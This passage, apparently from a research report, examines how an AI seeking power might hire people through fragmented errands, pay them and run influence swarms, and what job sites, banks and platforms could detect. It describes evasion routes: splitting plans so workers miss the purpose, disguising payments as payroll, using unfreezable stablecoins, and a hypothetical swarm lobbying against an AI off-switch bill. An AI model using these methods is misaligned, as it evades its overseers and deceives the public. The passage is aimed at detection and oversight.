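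People had to make up for Luna's mistakes in other ways. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where another agent hired the baristas, had similar problems. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The agent suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

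Most of these details come from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), so other AI-run employers may follow. By 2 December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* appeared, the screen in the shop showed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. Earlier reports had named older Claude models, but not all the same one.

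The staff did not need to believe in Luna to work for it. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews reports that others found working under an AI "nauseating and disgusting". Etzioni's account of paid work would predict this, and it fits the coordination-led route. But Luna controlled the staff's instructions but not their wages. If Luna had told the staff to do something Andon Labs opposed, the company could have replaced Luna and kept paying them. An agent that controlled both instructions and wages would have much more power over its workers.

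### Telling unauthorised hiring from ordinary business

To an applicant, Luna's recruitment looked much as an unauthorised agent's might. The applicant found a listing on a familiar site, talked to a voice on the phone and perhaps never learned that it belonged to an AI. But Andon Labs had leased the shop, knew about the hiring and was responsible for the staff. Three signs might reveal unauthorised hiring: an undisclosed employer, no person or organisation accountable for the agent, and roles unrelated to the agent's task. These signs are inferred from these cases, and nobody has tested them.

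If an employer hides that it is an AI, that is weak evidence that it is seeking power, since Luna sometimes did this while working for its principal's business. On RentAHuman, every post made through software carried the "human" label, so the label could not separate suspicious clients from harmless ones. The evidence would be stronger if the worker could not find out which person or company was the legal employer, even after asking. Ordinary employers usually have to name themselves before a job starts, if only on the contract. Small online jobs are an exception, because people often do them for clients known only by a username.

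The lack of an accountable principal is probably the most useful of the three signs. An investigator can ask who signed the contract, who would owe the worker money if the pay didn't arrive, and who can overrule the agent. For Andon Market, the answer to each question is Andon Labs. The investigator should then contact that person or company directly, because the agent could answer on their behalf. If the principal had never heard of the worker, that would be strong evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority, unless someone had hijacked it. But an AI could also recruit a willing person to sign contracts and answer the phone, as the human allies in Karnofsky's scenario might. That person would confirm the hiring, so the investigator would have to ask whether they were really the agent's principal.

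Judging whether a role fits the agent's task requires knowing the task. Luna's assignment was to open a shop, and it hired shop staff and a muralist. If it had hired someone to rent servers in another city, Andon Labs would have had good reason to ask why. Mistakes can also produce odd hires, as with the painter in Afghanistan, so a single strange role is a reason to ask questions but not enough to conclude that the agent is seeking power. Several hires that served the same unexplained purpose would be harder to explain as mistakes. A job board could rarely compare a role with the task, because it sees the advertisement but not the agent's instructions, and the principal, who has the instructions, may not know about the advertisement.

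## Splitting a plan into tasks whose workers do not see its purpose

Task fragmentation means dividing a plan into pieces so that no worker sees its purpose. An AI could hire a different person for each piece, through different websites, and tell each of them only what to do. This could keep anyone from seeing all the hires together and noticing that they served one unexplained purpose.

People doing ordinary work often don't know its purpose either. Someone who makes hinges may not know whether they will go on kitchen cupboards or hospital beds. The test is whether the workers would refuse if they knew the purpose. The hinge maker wouldn't mind either use, so this is ordinary division of labour. But a courier who leaves hard drives in a storage unit might well quit if he learned that an AI wanted them there so that nobody could shut it down.

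A man in London faced this choice in May 2025. According to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), he had agreed to help an acquaintance one night without knowing what the job was. The acquaintance set fire to a car and handed him a phone to film it. He filmed for two seconds, then put the phone down and ran off once he realised what was going on.

The arsonist knew he was setting a fire but not why his client wanted it. The client, whom he had never met and had saved in his phone as "EL Money", had promised him cash. He didn't know that the car he burned had once belonged to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, and the judge found that he didn't care who EL was or what EL wanted. Knowing the purpose might not have stopped him, but his ignorance still protected EL, because he couldn't have told the police what the fire was for.

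Investigators will rarely see a refusal like the one in London. They could test a worker deliberately only by explaining the plan's purpose, and if they already knew the purpose, they would have little need for the test.

Splitting a plan into tasks whose workers do not see its purpose should suggest that an AI is seeking power by organising people rather than by persuading them. People whom an AI has persuaded act for a purpose they believe in, so they must have heard of one. The sign isn't conclusive, because a propaganda campaign could also hire a designer without naming the client. Nobody has measured how often this proposed sign appears in either case.

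### The AI criminal mastermind

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook (2026) argues that an AI agent could plan a crime and carry it out through people hired on sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, who might not know enough to be guilty of anything. In one example, a user gets an agent to organise a terrorist attack, and the agent hands out five legal, harmless-looking errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event.

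Krook's introduction describes three scenarios:

- A user asks for something legal, and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. Told to "make me lots of money", it sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise meetings.
- Nobody can identify the user, so nobody can tell whether the agent was following orders.
- A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people, who may each know only about their own branch of the plan.

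Krook later adds the cases of a user who deliberately bypasses an agent's safeguards and a group of users who instruct an agent together. The pyramid scheme is the closest to power seeking because the agent exceeds its authority without being told to.

Under the innocent-agent principle in criminal law, a person who carries out an act without the guilty knowledge the crime requires is not guilty, and whoever used them is treated as the perpetrator. Krook's example is the English case of Saunders and Archer, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but did not convict the wife.

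Responsibility therefore passes from the workers to the planner. But if the planner is an AI, Krook argues, there may be nobody to convict. The AI is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent. The user who asked for money did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes the same problem as a "liability gap".

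Krook would close the gap by holding people responsible for what agents do. Users would face strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent or negligence, for risks that are common knowledge. This is modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers of dangerous animals responsible for the harm the animals cause. Deliberately bypassing an AI's safeguards would become an offence. Developers would face strict liability for risks to society as a whole, and courts could infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as they can in Australia. Hired workers might have to check suspicious jobs before accepting them. This would probably help detection most, because it would give many people a reason to ask what a job was for. Krook rejects punishing the AI itself, partly because a user could open a new chat and commit the same crime again.

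Krook's count probably exaggerates the liability gap. Krook finds someone clearly liable in only one of 20 outcomes, but the 20 come from counting four parties separately in each of five scenarios, and one of the four is always the AI. Prosecutors also need only one guilty person per crime.

### Someone has to light the fire

A more serious objection is that a plan for a violent crime usually includes a step that nobody could mistake for an errand, and whoever takes that step is guilty even if they don't know its purpose.

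The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) deals with such a case. In March 2024, three men set fire to warehouses in east London that shipped aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had commissioned the attack through Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicestershire. The prosecution accepted that the three men hadn't known why they were burning the warehouses, but the men were still sentenced to eight to ten years for the arson.

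The judge also ruled that the attack's terrorist connection made their offence more serious, although their ignorance reduced the effect. She compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case without asking what is in it. If the case holds medicine for a gravely ill patient, his crime is worse than he knew. The driver who took the men to the warehouses was acquitted of knowing involvement.

*Für Russland spioniert?* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026) reports a similar result from a court in Stuttgart in August 2026. A contact in Russian-occupied Mariupol had asked a man in Switzerland to get two parcels containing GPS trackers posted to Ukraine. The man passed the job to an acquaintance, who packed the parcels and asked someone else to post them. The court convicted the man in Switzerland because he could have recognised that a Russian state body was behind the job. It acquitted the other two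 because prosecutors couldn't prove that they had suspected this. The verdict was not yet final.

In the Stuttgart case, responsibility passed to someone higher up who knew enough to be guilty. If an AI had handed out the job instead, there might have been no such person, so the case gives some support to Krook's argument.

The objection is also weaker for power seeking than for violent crime. An AI that wanted Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" would need a building, machines and people to install them. It could get all of these without any worker committing a crime, so the police would have no obvious reason to investigate.

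### What gave the saboteurs away

Russia's recruitment of low-paid saboteurs in Europe is a well-documented human parallel. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, by the British think tank RUSI, describes ordinary people recruited through encrypted messaging apps and paid in cryptocurrency. It cites a count of two arson or serious sabotage incidents in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026), a Lithuanian account of an investigation by European broadcasters, reports that recruits receive single tasks and often don't know who they are really working for.

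The method is cheap but unreliable. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* quotes Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, calling it "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed. In the two London cases, EL paid nothing for the car because the film was too short, and Wagner apparently refused to pay Earl's full fee because the arson was clumsy.

Ordinary police work exposed the men at the warehouses. The CPS, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, lists evidence from security cameras, traffic cameras and mobile phones. The driver used a car registered in his own name, and one of the arsonists left a knife with his DNA on it at the scene. Police also recovered video of the fire that one of the men had livestreamed to Earl. Earl had discussed his activities with a drug customer, and an associate had boasted about them to a friend.

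Investigators started with a burning building and worked back to the people who had ordered the fire. Nothing on the prosecutors' list came from noticing that separate jobs belonged to one plan. If an AI paid only for legal errands, investigators would have no such event to start from.

The films are early evidence for one of the signs proposed above, that an AI seeking power mainly by organising people would have to check its workers' work. EL wanted a recording before paying, and Earl watched the fire live. Both cases are documented, but the clients were human, and two cases are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio.

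*Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 people who worked for Russia in Europe between 2022 and 2025, found that the networks they worked in were compartmentalised, apparently so that Russia could deny involvement. But Russian intelligence officers were inconsistent about security and quite often reused the same agents, which can connect jobs that would otherwise look unrelated. An AI could hire a new person for every task, and it might also be more careful than the officers were. We can't tell from court records how well careful fragmentation works, because they cover only the operations that somebody noticed.

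### Linking the pieces

Europol, the EU's police agency, warns in *EU SOCTA 2025* that authorities often assess acts of sabotage as single incidents at first. It compares the strategy behind them to a woodpecker weakening a tree through repeated small strikes.

Ten days after the London fire, for instance, arsonists attacked a warehouse in Spain. One company, Meest, had warehouses at both sites and delivered goods to Ukraine. Investigators looking at either fire alone might have suspected a business dispute or insurance fraud. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that a Dutch think tank examined 151 operations linked to Russia and concluded that support for Ukraine was the most important factor in the choice of targets, which nobody could have learned from one fire.

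Hiring platforms would face the same difficulty. Suppose an AI splits a plan into 40 tasks and spreads them evenly across eight platforms. Each task has a 2% chance of looking suspicious, independently of the others. Single odd jobs are too common to follow up, so a platform investigates a client only if it sees two. The chance that a particular platform sees at least two among its five tasks is

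1 − 0.98⁵ − (5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴) ≈ 0.4%

and the chance that any of the eight does is about 3%. If the platforms pooled their records, the chance of seeing at least two among all 40 would be

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ − (40 × 0.02 × 0.98³⁹) ≈ 19%

Pooling would also add up the honest clients' tasks that happen to look suspicious. Suppose honest clients post the same number of tasks in the same way, and each task has a 1% chance of looking suspicious. The likelihood ratios below compare harmful plans with honest clients, not one route with the other.

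| When a client is flagged | Harmful plans flagged | Honest clients flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records, two suspicious tasks | 3.0% | 0.78% | 3.9 |
| Pooled records, two suspicious tasks | 19% | 6.1% | 3.1 |
| Pooled records, three suspicious tasks | 4.6% | 0.75% | 6.1 |

If 10 out of 100,000 clients had harmful plans, pooling would catch about two of them, while separate records would probably catch none. But the number of honest clients flagged would rise from about 780 to about 6,100. Requiring three suspicious tasks would reduce that to about 750, but pooling would then catch only 4.6% of the harmful plans, not much more than the 3.0% that platforms could catch separately. Most of the improvement from 3% to 19% therefore comes from accepting more false alarms. If an AI made its tasks look as ordinary as everyone else's, all three ratios would fall to 1.

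Counting suspicious tasks is a crude way to use pooled records, though, because it ignores what the tasks are. The fires in London and Spain were informative because they shared a target. An investigator could similarly check whether one client's tasks fit together. For example, the client might have leased a building with a large power supply, bought servers and hired guards. A small company opening a data centre would do the same, so the investigator would still have to find out who the principal was and whether they knew about the work.

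Any of this requires knowing which tasks come from the same client, and an AI could open a different account on each platform. If investigators pooled a million tasks without knowing who had posted them, and 1% looked suspicious, they would have 10,000 suspicious tasks and about 50 million pairs to check. Krook discusses IDs that would tie everything an agent does to a human principal. Such IDs would make honest agents easier to trace, but an agent hiding from its principal would have good reason not to use its ID.

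Pooling everything would also put a great deal of private information in one place, including where workers had been, what they had bought and who had hired them. Almost all of it would be about people who had done nothing wrong. Platforms could instead share only suspicious-looking tasks and the client's identity. In the calculation above, this would catch just as many plans while keeping 99% of honest clients' tasks private. But it would miss a plan like the one in Krook's example, where the errands look alarming only in combination.

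## Payments made by AI agents and what financial monitoring can see

An AI that splits a plan among many workers and websites still has to pay for the work. If all the money leaves one account, the bank might notice a connection between the jobs that none of the hiring sites could. How much the bank would see depends on how the AI pays.

### How an agent could pay a courier

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) describes several payment methods that companies are testing. An agent could use any of them to pay a courier £60. The note was written for the International Monetary Fund but gives its authors' own views.

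One way an AI agent can pay is with a delegated card. The principal approves a card once with a payment company such as Stripe, which gives the agent a token that stands in for the card number. The agent presents the token at a checkout, and the bank that issued the card approves or refuses the payment. Few couriers take cards, so the agent would probably pay a hiring site, and the site would pay the courier. The issuing bank would see a £60 payment to the site, but not the courier's name or what he did.

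Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a record of what the principal agreed to. The principal signs a digital mandate, which might allow a particular agent to spend up to £200 on deliveries this month. The agent finds a seller and attaches the mandate to the payment. Software then checks the payment against the mandate using fixed rules, and if it passes, the money moves by card or another ordinary method. Whoever runs the check can compare what the agent is doing with what its principal authorised, which is usually very hard to do from outside. But a loosely worded mandate would let a lot through. For example, a mandate for deliveries would also cover moving hard drives to a storage unit, whatever the drives were for.

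The agent could also pay in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. It would send coins from its own digital wallet to the courier's. A related standard, x402, lets a website answer an agent's request with a price, which the agent pays automatically. That would suit renting server time better than paying a courier. Stablecoin payments usually appear on a public ledger that shows the amount, the time and both wallet addresses, but not the owners' names.

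Davidovic and Tourpe don't set out which institution sees what, so this table is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | What the paying side sees | What the receiving side sees | Who knows the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated card | The card's bank sees its customer, the hiring site and the amount | The courier's bank sees money from the site | The hiring site |
| Card with an AP2 mandate | The same, and whoever checks the mandate sees its limits | The same | The hiring site |
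| Stablecoin sent through exchanges | One exchange knows its customer and the receiving address | Another exchange knows the courier | Neither exchange |
| Stablecoin sent between private wallets | No institution, though the ledger is public | No institution | No institution |

An agent might not need any of these methods. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature already completes purchases on other companies' websites for customers. An agent with a web browser and saved card details could do the same, and the bank might mistake the payment for one the cardholder made.

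### A count of 177,436 tools

Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, studied what AI agents can do by counting the tools that developers publish for them. *How are AI agents used?* describes a search of the code-sharing site GitHub and the Smithery registry for MCP servers, small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. The search found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed documentation and unrelated code with help from an AI model, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026.

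The model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. To check its labels, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein measured use by monthly downloads from two public software registries, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

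Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mostly because developers were downloading tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These shares are approximate, since Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it.

The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, when they made up about 8% of servers. This 34-fold increase is close to the 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown no faster than the rest. Stein also found a trend towards tools for paying in cryptocurrency, which worries regulators because such payments are harder to reverse.

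The study covers public collections of tools and contains no individual payments. A developer can install a payment tool and never use it. The download figures leave out private tools and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, and an agent that pays through a browser doesn't need a payment tool. Stein suggests that later work should track agents' share of actual transactions. The count suggests that an AI that wanted to pay people could easily find the software. It doesn't show whether the AI would be organising people or persuading them, because a tool that can pay a courier can usually pay for advertising too.

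### What anti-money-laundering checks look for

Banks already monitor payments for signs of crime, under standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. The work has three stages:

1. The bank identifies each customer from reliable, independent documents or data.
2. Software compares the customer's payments with what the bank expects of them and with lists of warning signs, known as red flags.
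3. Staff look into the alerts, and if they suspect a crime, they send a suspicious activity report to a government unit. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

At the first stage, the bank learns who owns an account, but not who is operating it. An agent that uses its principal's account passes the check without deception, because the principal did open the account. An agent that wanted its own account would need a false identity or a person willing to help. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes criminals who created false identities by merging details from stolen documents with their own, and used AI-generated images to get past facial recognition.

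At the second stage, fraud models that rely on patterns of human behaviour become ineffective when agents make the payments, according to Davidovic and Tourpe. They offer no measurements, but the claim is plausible. A model might learn that a customer usually makes a few payments a day, in waking hours, from one phone. An honest agent that pays 20 suppliers in four minutes at 3 a.m. from a data centre then looks like a thief with a stolen card. As honest agents become common, the bank will have to train its model to ignore such bursts, and the model will then ignore them from misbehaving agents too.

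An AI agent could also make its payments harder to detect by spacing them out and making them look routine. The FATF warns that launderers could train a model on ordinary transactions, such as payroll, and generate payments that statistically resemble them. An AI could similarly disguise payments to its helpers as salaries by sending them on the last Friday of each month through a company with an unremarkable name.

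The larger difficulty is at the third stage, because the system exists to find criminal money and the financing of terrorism and weapons. If an AI paid for lawful errands with money its principal had given it for something else, the bank would have little reason to suspect a crime unless the principal complained.

FinCEN has also been telling banks to file fewer unhelpful reports. According to A-Team Insight's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on SARs*, it clarified in October 2025 that transactions near $10,000, the level at which banks must report cash, do not by themselves call for a suspicious activity report. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that banks also do not have to review an account by hand after reporting it to see whether the activity has continued. These changes are probably sensible for ordinary crime, but they make close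 scrutiny of a series of £60 payments less likely.

### What the authorities have said about agents

The FATF's 2025 paper on deepfakes comes closest, among official documents, to describing the coordination-led route. In one of its scenarios, launderers use AI to recruit and manage "mules", people who let others move money through their bank accounts. AI agents then send large numbers of tiny payments through hundreds of these accounts, often via gambling sites. If the mules do it for money, the AI is organising paid helpers. The FATF says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but doesn't say which, so this one can't count as a documented indication. In all four of the paper's scenarios, a human criminal sets the AI to work.

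The FATF returned to AI in its July 2026 update on cryptocurrency. *2026 FATF Targeted Update Summarised* (2026), by the compliance software vendor 21 Analytics, lists scams that use AI-generated identities, as well as AI agents that could find flaws in financial software. These are ways of stealing money. An AI seeking power by organising people would also have to spend money, and the update's findings on cryptocurrency transfers are more relevant to that.

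Under the FATF's "Travel Rule", companies that transfer cryptocurrency must collect the names of the sender and recipient and pass them on. The FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions had put the rule into law, but 55 of those 91 had not yet taken supervisory or enforcement action over it. The rule applies only where a company handles the transfer. Payments between private wallets are typically not covered by the duties to identify customers and report suspicions. According to 21 Analytics, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated such payments as high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected enough data to judge how common they were.

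Many established stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, even those held in private wallets. One issuer froze more than $29 million linked to suspected crime at a Cambodian financial group, which responded by launching its own stablecoin. An AI could likewise choose a coin that nobody can freeze, if its workers would accept it.

The US Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (March 2026) describes threats from fraudsters, North Korean hackers, ransomware gangs and sanctions evaders, all of them people or governments. The law that required the report covered AI as a way to detect crime. FinCEN's recent work has also dealt mainly with fraud and reporting. In October it withdrew two old proposals for rules on how financial institutions handle digital assets, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Kills Proposed Crypto Rules After Commenters Warn of Chilling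 Effect* (2026).

Other officials have begun to ask about agents directly. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes a congressional hearing in September at which lawmakers pressed the stablecoin issuer Circle on how to check identity when software starts a payment. In November the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, borrowing or investing at speed and scale.

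### Know Your Agent

Banks call their identity checks "Know Your Customer". Davidovic and Tourpe discuss extending these to "Know Your Agent", in which each financial agent would have a verifiable identity linked to a legal entity, such as a company. A bank or merchant would check who the agent is and whether its principal has authorised it to pay. The FCA is planning a framework that covers agent identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

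Vixio's *Latest Payments News* describes how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants and payment providers recognise authorised AI agents. Mastercard has a similar scheme. For cryptocurrency, developers have proposed public registries of agents and their reputations.

An agent hiding from its principal would avoid using an ID, but the lack of one would help investigators if most honest agents registered. If no hidden agent has an ID, and 80% of honest agents also lack one because ID schemes are new, a missing ID is only 1.25 times as likely for a hidden agent as for an honest one. If registration became normal and only 5% of honest agents lacked an ID, a missing ID would be 20 times as likely for a hidden agent.

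That only works if the bank can tell that software made the payment. An agent working through a browser could pass as its principal, who doesn't need an agent ID. The legal entity could also be a company that someone registered for the AI and then ignored. IDs also would not show whether an agent was organising people or persuading them.

Davidovic and Tourpe also suggest that a person should approve high-value or high-risk payments. This would probably catch an agent buying a building, but it would do little about an agent paying couriers, because the typical job on RentAHuman offered $25.

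### Which payments would separate the routes

Many small payments to unconnected people are the obvious sign that an AI is seeking power by organising people. Other activities produce similar payments, but most differ in some way that a bank could check. Payroll goes to the same people on regular dates. In many frauds, money arrives from victims and leaves almost immediately. Advertising money goes mostly to a few large companies. A delivery firm that uses casual couriers is the hardest to rule out, because its payments could be identical to the AI's.

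An AI agent's payments are also weaker evidence than they first appear of whether it is organising people or persuading them. A bank could not tell wages for errands from payments to the kind of followers that clients sought on RentAHuman.

The patterns below are proposals. Nobody has measured how often any of them appears in either route, so the ratings are judgements.

| Pattern | Evidence of route | Innocent or criminal lookalikes | Who could see it |
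|---|---|---|---|
| Small sums to many unconnected people | Moderate, for coordination | Casual labour, payroll, fraud | The payer's bank, if the agent pays people directly |
| Pay released after proof of a physical task | Strong, for coordination | Any honest delivery firm | The hiring site |
| Payments to workers alongside rent, servers and electricity | Strong, for coordination | A company opening a data centre | The payer's bank, if one account covers everything |
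| Most spending on advertising and social media accounts, little on labour | Strong, for persuasion | Any marketing agency | The payer's bank or card company |
| Money from a source the principal did not approve | None | Theft, or a hijacked agent | The bank, if it asks the principal |

The second pattern specifies a physical task because clients also ask paid followers for proof. The third and fourth depend on all of the agent's purchases taken together. A bank can learn very little from one payment to a courier, but a year of payments for couriers, storage, servers and a generator would be hard to explain as a publicity campaign.

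The last pattern concerns authority rather than route, and it may be the easiest to investigate. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026) describes a FinCEN analysis of cryptocurrency scams, which found that the way victims raise the money often reveals the fraud before any cryptocurrency moves. A bank could examine agents in the same way, checking where an account's money came from before checking where it goes.

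### Who could see the whole pattern

No institution is well placed to see everything. The payer's bank sees all the payments from one account, but if the agent pays through a hiring site, hundreds of workers appear as a single payee. The hiring site knows the workers and their jobs but not what the agent buys elsewhere. A card network sees payments from many banks but not stablecoin payments, which appear on a public ledger without names. The developer's logs might hold both the payments and the reasons for them.

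Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows American financial institutions to share information about suspected crime. Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026) reports that FinCEN encouraged them in June to use it more. But somebody has to become suspicious first, and payments for legal errands might never raise suspicion. Even with ordinary crime, it is uncertain how well banks can follow money through a chain of intermediaries. A congressional hearing in June addressed that question, according to PYMNTS's *AML Debate Shifts From Individual Transactions to Hidden Networks* (2026).

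If a bank froze an account, investigators could apply the part of the removal test that concerns money. Hiring sites could see whether workers abandoned their tasks, and social media companies could see whether people kept repeating the AI's message. The AI could spoil the test by switching to another account before the workers noticed, so investigators would have to check that the workers had gone unpaid.

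Before any of that, a bank that has doubts about an account can ask its customer. The FATF describes a financial institution that noticed odd payments by a company and requested photographs of its premises. The photographs closely resembled a forgery from an earlier high-risk customer, which indicated that the company was probably fictitious. If an agent operates the account, the bank would need to contact the principal directly, as with a suspicious hire. The principal can read the whole statement and knows what the agent was supposed to buy.

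## Mass influence campaigns and what platforms can detect

An AI that relied on persuasion might buy little except servers and advertising, so the social media companies that carried its messages would see more of its activity than banks would. These companies already look for influence campaigns, which are organised efforts to shift the views of a large audience, often through accounts that hide who runs them. But they developed their methods to catch people and simple software, and AI agents could behave differently from both.

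### From bot networks to AI swarms

In an older bot network, automated accounts repeat the same messages, often on a fixed schedule, so that a platform's ranking software treats the messages as popular and shows them to more people. Human operators can write more convincingly, but they are slow and expensive. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

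Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI to remove many of the limits on mass influence campaigns. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adjust to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

Suppose an AI were trying to defeat a bill requiring an off switch on powerful AI systems. It could run one account as a nurse who worries about hospital software failing, and another as a retired electrician who worries about jobs. Both accounts might post about football and the weather for months before mentioning the bill. If the posts about jobs persuaded more people, the AI could have the nurse bring up jobs too. A reader who followed both would see two neighbours who seemed to have reached the same view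 independently. People often judge an opinion partly by how many of their peers seem to hold it, so this false agreement could be more persuasive than either account alone.

There is no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first, and they describe four levels of capability:

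- **AI-assisted content:** people use a model to write, translate or vary messages.
- **Coordinated personas:** many accounts with different identities push one message, largely under human direction.
- **Adaptive campaigns:** agents change their messages or targets in response to what happens, with less supervision.
- **Goal-revising swarms:** agents also change their intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks among themselves. This level is still speculative.

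An AI seeking power for itself would have no human strategist, so it would probably need to be able to run at least an adaptive campaign.

### What platforms mean by "coordinated"

Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for fake accounts that act together. Despite the word "coordinated", this is usually a sign of the persuasion-led route. "Coordinated" here refers to the accounts, whereas "coordination" in "coordination-led route" refers to people carrying out tasks for an AI.

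An AI that runs 100 fake accounts gains human help only when readers change their minds and then vote, campaign or put pressure on officials. Running the accounts does not in itself organise anybody, and the removal test classes the readers' help as persuasion-led. Some of the accounts might belong to paid people, like the followers for hire on RentAHuman, but the campaign would still depend on the readers.

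### Accounts, networks and whole campaigns

Platforms can examine accounts one at a time, compare them with one another, or follow a story as it spreads.

Regular posting times, such as every 20 minutes all night, can reveal an automated account. Platforms can also look for duplicated text and for technical records that several accounts share. But a language model can word every post differently, and software can vary the posting times, so these signs would mostly catch carelessly run swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests also checking whether a persona's details, such as its profile picture, accent and life story, fit together.

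Comparing accounts can reveal links that no single account shows. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method that measures how much two accounts re-share the same posts. If every post counted equally, two accounts that each re-shared five posts, four of them the same, would have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. But the method gives more weight to posts that few accounts share, because thousands of strangers might re-share the same viral video but are unlikely to pick the same four comments about a local planning dispute.

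On a large platform, many innocent accounts will look suspiciously similar by chance. One million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if one innocent pair in a million matched, the platform would find 500,000 of them. Investigators can reduce these false alarms by looking for groups in which every account matches every other. Ten accounts form 45 pairs, and it would be very unusual for all 45 to match by chance. But members of a union or a fan club might match because they follow the same news and encourage one another to share it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to distinguish from a swarm.

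Other signs appear only when investigators look at a whole campaign. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions accounts that divide up roles, claims that move from source to source, and messages that change after feedback. A platform may miss these signs if the campaign spreads across several websites, and outside researchers often have even less access to the data.

Varying the wording of posts weakens any detector that looks for copied text. It has less effect on software that compares meaning, and no effect on records of which accounts re-share each other's posts. An AI could avoid leaving such a record by keeping its accounts from re-sharing each other's posts, but it would lose an easy way to make a message look popular.

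Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for improbable patterns of coordination, with public audits. This would let platforms act against fake accounts without deciding which opinions are true. The researchers concede that attackers could train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. Platforms may also be reluctant to search thoroughly, because fake accounts increase the activity figures that bring in revenue.

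### Fifty agents and one hashtag

To test whether AI agents would coordinate without human guidance, Orlando and colleagues built a small imitation of X with 50 users, all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told ten of these users, the campaigners, to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

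The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Shared plan | Ordinary users |
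|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in re-shared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

The campaigners coordinated almost as much when they knew who their teammates were as when they shared a plan. If real swarms behaved this way, investigators looking for orders passed between accounts might find none.

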